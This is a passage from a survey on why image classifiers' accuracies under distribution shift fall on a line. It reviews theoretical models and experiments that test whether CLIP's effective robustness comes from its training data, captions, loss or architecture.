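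In the first OOD column, both ratios are 1.1, and the OOD accuracies of 46%, 57% and 68% fall on a straight line. In the second column, the ratios are 4 and 0, and the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%. Model 2 is 20 points above the line through the other two even though the models are perfectly ordered on both distributions, so ordering alone isn't enough to produce a line.

Images that all three models get right, or all get wrong, don't affect whether the points form a straight line, because a change in their share moves all three points up or down by the same amount. So every model can lose a lot of accuracy while the points still form a straight line.

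Real ratios are only roughly equal, so Mania and Sra limit how far they can vary. For every pattern in which the three models don't all succeed or all fail, they require the OOD probability q to satisfy

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

where p is the ID probability. The middle model is then off the line through the other two by at most (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 times the harmonic mean of the two gaps in ID accuracy, plus a small term from ν₁ and ν₂.

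Accuracies may not line up if the distributions are similar but the models aren't. In another counterexample, three models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy make their mistakes independently, and the two distributions are as close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The OOD accuracies can then be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line through the other two. If the models were ordered, it could be off by at most 5.5 points.

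### Checking the assumptions on real models

Mania and Sra checked both assumptions on 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had evaluated. The dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of them. It would be 14% for two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% if their mistakes were independent. Across all 274,560 patterns from sets of three models, the limits held with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38 and ν₁ and ν₂ below 0.01. For 95% of the patterns, the limits held with δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25 and ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005.

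These values explain why the accuracies fall roughly on a line better than they explain why the fit is so close. Across the full range of models, from 21% to 83% accuracy, the general bound with the wider limits is about 11 points, even if the models are perfectly ordered. The largest actual deviation from a straight fit was 4.4 points, and on the probit scale it was 1 point.

CIFAR-10 fits the argument less well. Its replica requires δ₂ = 1.7, which makes the guarantee nearly useless, yet its line is about as tight as ImageNet's. This is partly because the limits measure how far each ratio is from 1, while a straight line only requires the ratios to be close to each other. The fitted slope on CIFAR-10 was 1.69, so typical ratios must be well above 1. The most extreme ratios also occur only in patterns that cover at most 3% of the original images.

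The probit scale may matter less than its good fit suggests. On these 66 models, a straight line had an R² of 0.988 on the raw accuracies and 0.998 on the probit scale, but a two-segment linear fit reached 0.997. Mania and Sra suggest that the probit scale could fit well by luck, because the models lie close to the limits of their bounds.

They acknowledge that their argument also leaves open why the models make such similar mistakes. The cause could be the shared training data, the kinds of model, or something else. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) supports the connection between similarity and the line. It reports that when accuracies follow a tight line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows almost the same line. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife images, where accuracy has no tight line, agreement doesn't have one either. This correlation doesn't settle why the networks agree.

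### A Gaussian model with an exact slope

Miller and colleagues derive a probit line without assuming anything about similarity, but only for very simple data. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Each input x is drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θ·x.

The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity is Gaussian, with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so

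Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. Now let the shift rescale the means by α and the noise by γ, and also move the means by a distance s in a random direction Δ of length 1. The new mean is αμ + sΔ and the new standard deviation is γσ. Repeating the calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (s/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The slope depends only on how the shift changes class separation relative to the noise, not on the classifier. The second term is the deviation from the line. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed θ, so the deviation approaches zero as d grows. With 95% probability, it is at most 2.7 · s/(γσ√d).

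In a simulation with d = 100,000, Miller and colleagues set α = 0.7 and γ = 1. The line then predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy, and 72.2% for one with 80%. Logistic regression and ridge regression followed the line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the proof doesn't cover.

The formula doesn't apply directly to ImageNet. It implies that a model with 50% ID accuracy also has 50% OOD accuracy, so a model above 50% ID can't fall below 50% OOD, yet AlexNet did on ImageNetV2. This doesn't refute the general idea, because 50% isn't chance level with 1,000 classes, but a realistic version would need an intercept, which the two-class model lacks.

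### Shifts that destroy the Gaussian line

The derivation requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows θ can choose Δ to point in the opposite direction, which makes θ·Δ/‖θ‖ equal to −1 instead of near zero. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy can then have very different OOD accuracies, as happens with adversarial images.

The linear trend also fails when the shift changes the shape of the noise. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 84.1% of examples right, as does one that uses only the second. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 to both features reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 81.4% and the second's to 57.8%. If the shift instead doubles the variance of each feature, both accuracies fall to 76.0%.

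Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can differ in how much they rely on faint but clean features, so ID accuracy alone can't always predict their accuracy under a shift. It can when the shift multiplies all the variances by the same factor. Miller and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 shift with correlated noise to test this prediction, so the better linear fit it produced is evidence for the theory.

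### Linear relations in random-feature regression

Other derivations start from regression, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference from the true value. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so training fits only the output weights. The shift is a covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

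Their assumptions are strong. The inputs are Gaussian, with different covariance matrices in training and at test time, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. The number of training examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions.

An exact line appears when there are more hidden units than training examples and no penalty on the size of the weights. The error on either test set then has the form

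E = A + B · t

where t depends on the width of the network but not on the test set, while A and B depend on the test set but not on the width. Since t is the same for both errors, eliminating it leaves a straight line with slope B_OOD/B_ID.

If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for shifts that emphasise directions in which the training data varied little, and at most 1 for shifts that emphasise directions in which it varied a lot. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the same pattern in ImageNet results, where the slope is above 1 for a set of greyscale images and below 1 for an easy set on which human annotators largely agreed.

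The relation curves strongly when there are fewer hidden units than training examples. A ridge penalty, which is applied to the squared size of the weights, causes only small deviations from a straight line. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on these deviations that shrinks to zero as the penalty does.

Lee and colleagues also trained random-feature models on real images, but the models' errors did not follow a clear line on Camelyon17 or on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels, which the theory assumes does not happen. For Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues instead suspect repetitive test images, and neither group has ruled out the other's explanation. Disagreement between the random-feature models did follow a line on Camelyon17,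 whereas agreement between the deep networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line* did not, so that pattern also depends on the kind of model.

### From squared error to classification

The surveys measure accuracy rather than squared error, and their models differ in much more than width. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) covers both measures for linear models with a ridge penalty. It also assumes Gaussian inputs and very high dimension, but it lets the loss function, the strength of the penalty, the amount of training data and the label noise vary.

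For squared error, they get an exact line only if the shift is unrelated to the task, meaning that it doesn't favour or suppress the directions that matter most for the labels. Classification doesn't need this condition. If the test data also has no directions that were absent from training, the two error rates satisfy

log tan(π · err_OOD) = log tan(π · err_ID) + c

This is a line with slope 1 on a scale very similar to a probit scale. The constant c depends on how strongly the shift favours or suppresses the important directions. With c = ln 2, an ID error of 10% corresponds to an OOD error of 18.3%, and an ID error of 20% to an OOD error of 30.8%. If the test data contains new directions, some OOD error remains even when the ID error goes to zero.

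So the shift changes the intercept here, whereas in Miller and colleagues' model it changes the slope. LeJeune and colleagues think the lines for regression and classification arise through independent mechanisms.

Their result also depends on the features being fixed, because different features give different curves. When they trained several networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits and tested them on a harder digit collection, each architecture followed its own curve, and the theory fitted ResNet-50 poorly. This makes it harder to explain why so many architectures share one line on ImageNet. Mania and Sra's argument allows for different features, but only because it assumes that the models make similar mistakes.

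### What a model above the line must do

If a new model and a baseline have equal ID accuracy, the share of ID test images that only the new model gets right must equal the share that only the baseline gets right. On the shifted test set, the two shares can differ, and their difference is the new model's accuracy advantage. CLIP is 5.8 points more accurate than a ResNet-101 on ImageNetV2, so the images that only CLIP gets right must make up at least 5.8% of that test set.

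This can happen in two ways in Mania and Sra's framework. The new model may already make different mistakes on ImageNet, so that u is large. Or the images that only it recognises may be much more common after the shift, which would mean the two distributions are further apart than results from the older models showed. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP is unlike earlier models, but they leave the analysis to future work.

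Their measured limits don't settle the question. If the wider limits still held with CLIP included, a 5.8-point gap would be possible with u as low as 4.6%, which is normal for pairs of ImageNet models. Under the narrower limits, u would have to be at least about 15%, close to the 18% expected if two models made mistakes independently. Later work on fine-tuning measured the overlap in mistakes directly.

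Different training data could produce either result. A model trained on many sketches may recognise sketches that every ImageNet model misses. In the Gaussian model, Miller and colleagues note that pretraining data may contain information about the direction of the shift, Δ. The classifier is then no longer independent of Δ, and θ·Δ/‖θ‖ can be clearly positive. A random direction in 100,000 dimensions gives a value of about 0.003, so an alignment of 0.1 would be about thirty times larger. More data from the original distribution doesn't add this information, which fits the finding that a larger training set moves a model along the line rather than above it.

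None of these theories derives CLIP's height above the line from its data. Mania and Sra's limits come from running the models on both test sets, so they describe a deviation only after someone has measured it. Miller and colleagues' model permits a deviation when the pretraining data is informative about Δ, but gives no way to calculate that information from a collection of images. The regression results compare models trained on a single distribution, and none of the theories includes captions or a contrastive loss. Even for random-feature models, Lee and colleagues could estimate only the slope from the images. They had to fit the intercept because it depends on an unknown amount of label noise.

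## Controlled training experiments: data against objective, language and architecture

Fang and colleagues tried to train the models that the surveys lacked. OpenAI's training images are private, so they couldn't retrain CLIP on them with ordinary labels. Instead, they used smaller public datasets and tested each candidate cause separately. They conclude that the choice of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness, and that captions, prompts and the contrastive loss contribute little or nothing. Some of their tests are much stronger than others, and later experiments contradict part of the conclusion.

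### Training-set size

CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Fang and colleagues rely on two earlier studies to rule out this difference as a cause of CLIP's robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, keeping between a half and 1/32 of the images in each class. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy, but the models stayed on the ImageNetV2 line. They also cut the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125 and tested every model on the same 125 classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Miller and colleagues ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 with subsets as small as 1% of the training images, and the line still fitted with an R² of 0.99.

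These tests only add images from the same source as the old ones, whereas a web dataset usually grows by taking in new sources. Taori and colleagues also point out that all their subsets are smaller than ImageNet, so size might begin to matter once accuracy on the original distribution is near its ceiling. The ResNet-101 trained on Google's 300 million images has a ρ near zero, which is some evidence that size isn't sufficient at a larger scale either.

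### Captions or labels on the same images

Testing the effect of captions requires images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet came with only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, where uploaders had written titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues recovered this text. They started from the 14.2 million web addresses in a 2011 release of ImageNet, kept the Flickr images in the standard 1,000 classes, and discarded those that weren't in the usual training set or had profane text. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images. The class name appears in the text for 94% of them, and the median caption is 17 words long.

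They trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. Both used the same image encoder, a variant of ResNet-50. The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%, so comparing these two directly would say little about robustness. Classifiers trained on fractions of the dataset provide a better comparison, because their accuracies are close to CLIP's:

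| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| CLIP with OpenAI's text encoder, frozen | 38.3% | 30.2% | 15.5% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| Classifier, 60% of images | 41.2% | 33.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.2% |

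On the shifted sets, the CLIP rows are mostly not clearly higher than the neighbouring classifier rows, which suggests that captions did not make the image encoder more robust. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the first CLIP model is about a point less accurate than expected of a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet it is about two points more accurate than expected, far less than the 40-point advantage that OpenAI's CLIP had there over a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy. The training recipes also differed in optimizer and length, which could explain gaps of one or two points.

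A text encoder may not learn much about language from half a million captions, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, and a randomly initialized image encoder. This gave the new model much of what CLIP had learned about language without giving it any of CLIP's images. Accuracy rose to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness didn't increase.

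Another variant replaced the captions with the template "A photo of a {label}." CLIP training then reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly better than the classifier, so the extra words in real captions had been hurting ImageNet accuracy. Trained on all of ImageNet, the template version reached 76.6%, and Fang and colleagues report that it behaves like an ordinary classifier under shift. OpenAI's best CLIP also has a text encoder, uses the same kind of loss and scores nearly the same on ImageNet (76.2%), yet it is well above the line while the template version is on it. The obvious remaining difference is their training data. But the template captions contain no more information than the labels, so this comparison can't show what rich captions would add at high accuracy.

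### The images without most of the language: YFCC-15M

These experiments show that CLIP training on ImageNet's pictures doesn't produce CLIP's robustness. CLIP training on YFCC-15M, a dataset of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, does produce some effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test by removing most of the language from this dataset.

The experiment began with an image encoder trained with SimCLR on the YFCC images, without their text. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and to give other images different ones.

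To turn this encoder into a classifier, Fang and colleagues searched each image's title and description for the names and synonyms of ImageNet classes. An image whose text matched exactly one class got that label, and they discarded the rest. This left 1.69 million images, or 11.4% of the dataset. The labels were noisy and very unevenly distributed, with one image in the rarest class and 280,351 in the commonest, and 47 ImageNet classes had no images at all. One pass through these labels, sampling the classes equally often, gave the best result:

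| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

In both rows, accuracy on the shifted sets is about 53% of ImageNet accuracy, and Fang and colleagues report that the two models have similar effective robustness. Training on ImageNet's images gave a worse result. The ImageNet-Captions classifier with 41.2% ImageNet accuracy averages 17.0% on four shifted sets, or 14.2% with ImageNet-A included. The YFCC classifier is more accurate under shift, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 5.5 points lower. The encoders have different architectures, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it supports the view that the images matter.

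The pretraining on images was essential because the classifier Fang and colleagues trained from scratch on the 1.69 million labelled images reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison.

The YFCC experiment reduces the role of language without eliminating it. Captions still supplied the labels, and an image needed English text to be included in YFCC-15M. The classifier had no text encoder and used no information from the captions beyond the class name. The experiment also compares the classifier only with a CLIP model trained on YFCC, so it doesn't show that the classifier can match OpenAI's CLIP model, which is far more accurate.

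### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Testing the effect of language at prediction time doesn't require retraining CLIP. In more than a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues changed the templates, the class names, the number of templates (from 1 to 80) and the number of synonyms per class. Some templates were random words around the class name.

The choice of prompt substantially changed CLIP's accuracy. A few prompts also raised its effective robustness, ρ, but only by making it less accurate. As a baseline, Fang and colleagues replaced a growing share of CLIP's answers with random guesses, which can also raise ρ. The prompts raised ρ no more than random guessing did, so prompt wording doesn't explain CLIP's effective robustness. This result applies to prompts used on fixed test sets. It doesn't contradict the earlier gain from giving CLIP each dataset's own class names, because that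 change also corrects a mismatch between categories.

To test the contrastive loss, they evaluated SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV models pretrained on ImageNet. These methods learn by comparing versions of images, without captions, and differ in how they choose and group the images they compare. All the models had little or no effective robustness. Together with the result from the template-trained model, this is good evidence that training on ImageNet's images with a contrastive loss isn't enough to produce effective robustness.

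A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a non-contrastive model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. MAE models pretrained on ImageNet had higher effective robustness than the contrastive ones, though much lower than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave the cause open, but this result counts against any strong claim that the training objective has no effect when the images stay the same.

### Classifiers trained from captions

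Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, dispute the claim that the objective contributes so little. They compared image-text models with ordinary classifiers on several web datasets, using class names found in the captions as the classifiers' labels. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the image-text models on about 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images with text, and on the 12 million pairs of CC-12M, another web collection. On YFCC, the classifiers were always less robust.

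So the effect of the loss changed direction with the dataset. This contradicts both the claim that captions make models more robust in general and the stronger claim that only the images matter. The YFCC result also seems to conflict with what Fang and colleagues found, probably because their classifier began with SimCLR pretraining on all 14.8 million images, which may have made up for the information lost when captions became labels. Neither group tested this explanation.

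Most of these models had low ImageNet accuracy, and Feuer and colleagues warn against extending a trend from such models to accurate ones when the loss function changes. They therefore built a smaller task with 100 ImageNet classes, on which models can reach high accuracy with less data. Part of its training data is a version of ImageNet-Captions with over 50,000 newly labelled images, and the rest comes from other collections. Here are three of the mixtures, with "shifted" standing for the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A:

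| Training images | Number | Image-text, ID | Image-text, shifted | Classifier, ID | Classifier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 124,000 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 80.1% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-100 and OpenImages | 259,000 | 57.5% | 25.1% | 83.4% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet-100, OpenImages and LAION | 713,000 | 53.0% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 54.6% |

The classifiers are far more accurate on every test, but their ID accuracy is 23 to 30 points higher, so we can't tell from the table which loss gives more effective robustness. The effect of the data is clearer. Adding the LAION images raised the classifier's accuracy under shift by 15 points and left its ID accuracy almost unchanged. The image-text model also improved under shift, even though its ID accuracy fell. These numbers are among the clearest evidence that changing the training images can raise a model above its earlier trend, whichever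 loss it uses, although Feuer and colleagues emphasise the loss function.

When trained on the LAION images alone, with labels taken from captions, the classifier learned nothing useful, while the image-text model reached 40.2%. The classifier could use noisy web images only when it also had reliably labelled ones. In another test, Feuer and colleagues removed every caption word that wasn't in a class name or the prompt. The image-text model's ID accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and its shifted accuracy from 21.7% to 17.7%. The ratio of shifted to ID accuracy barely changed (0.378 to 0.372), so the extra words seem to have helped the model learn the task more than they helped it withstand the shift.

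Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger study with the same 100 classes in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million images and got 92.7% ID accuracy and 70.2% under shift. They report that these results are comparable to those of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. At the data scales they tested, image-text training had no robustness advantage over classification.

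This shows that high accuracy under shift doesn't require a text encoder or hundreds of millions of images. But we can't conclude that classification uses data 170 times more efficiently, because the 2.4 million images were largely chosen for ImageNet classes, while CLIP was trained on a broad set of images not tailored to the task. The test is also narrow, since only 35 of the 100 classes occur in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

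The study also compares training datasets while keeping the architecture, loss and approximate number of images the same. A ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million images from standard ImageNet gets 95.6% on the 100 classes and 50.5% under shift, while one trained on about as many images from the mixed dataset gets 90.8% and 65.5%. The model trained on the mixed dataset is therefore 15 points better under shift, despite its lower ID accuracy.

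The study also reports that larger datasets improve robustness. This seems to conflict with the subsampling tests by Taori and colleagues, which changed only the number of images or classes within ImageNet. But the study's larger training sets combine more sources, so size and variety increase together.

### A comparison that favours image-text training

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde had reached a conclusion much more favourable to language in an earlier survey, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022). They called a model robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on natural shifts. Of more than 200 models, only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC met both criteria. All three combine contrastive image-text training, at least 400 million noisy examples, a high-capacity image encoder and enough training to reach high accuracy.

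The absolute threshold measures something different from ρ, so a model can be far above the trend line and still fail the threshold. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model, which uses a ViT-B/32 vision transformer as its encoder, scores 63.3% on ImageNet and keeps 76.7% of that accuracy under distribution shift. Both figures are too low to meet the threshold.

Only three models succeeded, and all three have all four properties, so the comparison can't show how much each property contributes. The strongest hint that language matters comes from SEER, which learned from a billion images without captions. It scores 85.8% on ImageNet but keeps only 68% of that accuracy under shift. However, an image-only model must be trained on labels before it can name ImageNet's classes, while CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC classify zero-shot. SEER therefore differs from them in its exposure to ImageNet labels as well as its lack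 of captions.

### Architecture

Fang and colleagues did not test architecture systematically. They rely on Radford and colleagues' CLIP models, which are above the trend line with either ResNets or vision transformers as image encoders. Ordinary ResNets trained on ImageNet help define that line, so the transformer architecture can't be the main reason ResNet-based CLIP models are above it. Taori and colleagues likewise found that, among models trained on ImageNet, new architectures brought little robustness beyond what their higher accuracy predicted.

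Feuer and colleagues (2023), by contrast, report that architecture can have a strong effect even when the training data is held fixed. Their main example compares two networks trained only on ImageNet. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scores 71.6% on ImageNet and averages 26.6% under shift. VOLO-D5, a recent network with a modified attention mechanism, scores 85.7% and 59.4%, so its gain over VGG-16 is more than twice as large under shift as on ImageNet.

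That ratio isn't enough to establish effective robustness. The average includes ImageNet-A, where the trend bends sharply at a ResNet-50's accuracy, and VGG-16 is below the bend and VOLO-D5 is far above it. Feuer and colleagues avoid the linear fit because their models have different training sets, so they don't compute how much of VOLO-D5's gain the old trend would have predicted.

Their controlled comparison of a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer gives a more modest picture:

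| Training data | ResNet-50, ID | ResNet-50, shifted | Transformer, ID | Transformer, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 50.5% | 94.2% | 47.4% |
| Mixed dataset, same approximate size | 90.8% | 65.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |
| Full ImageNet collection, then ImageNet | 93.9% | 53.8% | 95.7% | 54.3% |

In the first and last rows, the two architectures have similar accuracy on both tests. On the mixed dataset, the transformer is much less accurate both under shift and on familiar images. Transformers generally need more data to match convolutional networks, so the gap under shift may mostly reflect the transformer's lower accuracy on familiar images.

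Architecture may still matter for particular shifts. In 2022 experiments, Feuer and colleagues found that results on ImageNetV2 depended more on architecture than results on the other test sets did, and that a few non-ResNet models outperformed nearly all the others. Architecture may therefore have some effect on ρ, but the evidence gives no reason to think that it explains the large gap between CLIP and ImageNet models.

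### Image-only and image-text training on the same web images

Recent experiments compare captions with no text at all on larger web datasets. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public image-text dataset. Both models used the same vision transformer and trained for 20 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it for each task:

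| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test images) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |

Accuracy drops from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 by 12.8 points for CLIP and 12.9 for DINO, so training with captions did not visibly improve robustness. It did help with categories that look alike, such as car models. An analysis of image pairs on which the encoders disagree suggests this is because CLIP tends to group images by the type of object or by text in the picture, while DINO responds more to colour and style.

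Liu and colleagues' result agrees with Fang and colleagues', as they say, but it covers only part of the question. The comparison uses ImageNetV2, the shift on which OpenAI's CLIP had its smallest advantage, and includes no sketches or renditions, where sensitivity to style could well matter. The linear classifiers also learned from ImageNet's labels, whereas CLIP's largest advantage appears in zero-shot use. Liu and colleagues also say that the scale of the data governs robustness, but their controlled experiment didn't vary scale.

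At a much larger scale, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained CLIP and an improved version of DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 2 billion web images. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected each image encoder to a language model and tested the pair on 16 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while DINO's kept improving and had the higher average from 5 billion on. DINO models trained on ImageNet instead did consistently worse and did not improve with size.

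In these experiments, CLIP's lead in answering questions about pictures shrank with scale. We would expect it to grow if captions taught image encoders something essential that appears only with enough data, so this makes that objection to Fang and colleagues less plausible. The result can't settle the dispute about CLIP's position above the line, because answering questions about pictures isn't a measure of effective robustness.

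Two other studies do find some benefit from language. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses training sets with controlled mixtures of visual styles, such as clip art, paintings and sketches. The CLIP models were consistently a little more robust than classifiers, possibly because captions contain more information than labels. The advantage was clearer when training included the test style but not the tested classes in that style. When training excluded the style entirely, classifiers sometimes matched CLIP. More varied training styles also made classifiers more robust, even without captions.

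*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that the effect of language depends on how it enters training. When language supplements ordinary labels, matching images to descriptions of their classes is more reliable for ID accuracy, while passing image features through a frozen part of a language model seems to improve robustness to superficial cues more. These experiments weren't web-scale, but they suggest that a null result for one kind of language training doesn't necessarily apply to others.

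### From 15 million images to 400 million

ImageNet-Captions has less than 1/800 as many images as CLIP's training set, and YFCC-15M has about 1/27 as many. Fang and colleagues therefore explain CLIP using experiments on much smaller models, most of which score below 60% on ImageNet.

The negative results on prompts and architecture need little extrapolation, because the prompt experiments used an already trained CLIP model and the evidence on architecture comes from OpenAI's own family of models. The template-trained model, with 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, shows that a contrastive loss with a text encoder isn't sufficient at CLIP's level of accuracy either. The training images have a positive effect in both small and accurate models, including Feuer and colleagues' classifiers, which have over 80% ID accuracy on 100 classes.

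The claim that captions add nothing at CLIP's scale is less certain. Captions and varied images might reinforce each other, in which case testing captions on ImageNet's fairly uniform pictures would miss the effect. The YFCC experiment tested captions with more varied images, but only on models with 36 to 38% accuracy. In a 2023 survey of more than 650 models, Feuer and colleagues found limited evidence that image-text training may have an advantage above 400 million examples. They caution that their largest classifiers had half as much data as the largest image-text models, and that the architectures had little in common.

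CLIP's robustness doesn't require anything unique to OpenAI's undisclosed dataset. In the 2022 meta-analysis, a CLIP model trained on 400 million public LAION pairs scores 60.3% on ImageNet and keeps 76.3% of that accuracy under distribution shift. OpenAI's model with the same encoder scores 63.3% and keeps 76.7%. Both datasets consist of captioned web images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the captions or the images are responsible for the robustness.

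Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an effect of language. Fang and colleagues hold the images fixed and find that captions mostly don't improve the model. But captions made it practical to assemble the images, since nobody had to sort hundreds of millions of pictures into consistent classes. Fang and colleagues accept this indirect role, and Feuer and colleagues similarly describe captions as mainly a way to filter data. Removing the captions from the same images should therefore change CLIP's robustness only a little, though without captions at any stage the dataset itself would have been different.

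A direct test would train a CLIP model and either a classifier or an image-only model on the same several hundred million image-text pairs, with the same encoder. It would then compare them at about 75% ImageNet accuracy on sketches and renditions as well as ImageNetV2. In 2023, Feuer and colleagues knew of no publicly released vision transformer trained as a classifier at that scale. Fan and colleagues have since trained image-only and image-text encoders on the same 2 billion images, which provides most of what this test needs. An image-only encoder would still need labels to name the classes, and a fair comparison with zero-shot CLIP would require labels from a source other than ImageNet.

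## Which properties of the pretraining data matter

Training on web pictures instead of ImageNet can raise a model above the trend line for ImageNet-trained models, but it changes many things at once. A web collection is usually larger than ImageNet. It covers more kinds of objects, in very unequal numbers, and includes drawings, logos and paintings as well as photographs. It may also contain copies of the test images. Any of these differences could be responsible for CLIP's effective robustness, so attributing it to "the data" doesn't identify the cause.

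### Six web sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained separate CLIP models on six public collections of captioned images. They used a ResNet-50 image encoder throughout and varied the number of images and the length of training. The models trained on each collection therefore had a range of accuracies, which gave that collection its own trend line on each shifted test set.

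| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs | Shifts on which it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | None |
| LAION | Web pages in the Common Crawl archive | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock-image site | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
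| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | None |

On ImageNetV2, all six pretraining sources produced nearly the same trend line. On the other shifts, the lines differed widely, and no source was best on all of them. Careful curation didn't guarantee a good result, since Wikipedia's images did not beat those from lightly filtered web pages.

The ranking of these sources changes with the test set, so we can't order them by a single level of quality. The kinds of images in each source may explain its strengths. RedCaps consists mostly of photographs that people posted themselves, which may look like ObjectNet's household scenes, and a stock-image site sells many illustrations. But these explanations are guesses, because the sources also differ in their captions and in the objects they cover.

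Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of YFCC and LAION were less robust on each shift than models trained only on the better source for that shift. With 7.5 million pairs from each source, the mixture's line fell between the lines of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs made the models more accurate but left them on nearly the same line as the smaller equal mixture.

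When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weight, the combined predictions fell on nearly the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. The same was true when they averaged six models, each trained on one of the six sources. A dataset builder can therefore estimate the effect of adding a new source by training one model on it, without retraining on the whole collection.

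Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing data sources "dilutes" robustness. That is right for any single shift, but mixing can still improve the worst result across several shifts. If one source gives poor results on sketches and another gives poor results on unusual viewpoints, an equal mixture could have a better worst case than either source alone, though it wouldn't be the best on either test.

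### A theoretical account of mixing

Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model explains why classifiers fall on a line, but the slope in that model doesn't depend on the training data. Nguyen and colleagues extend it so that different training sets produce different lines.

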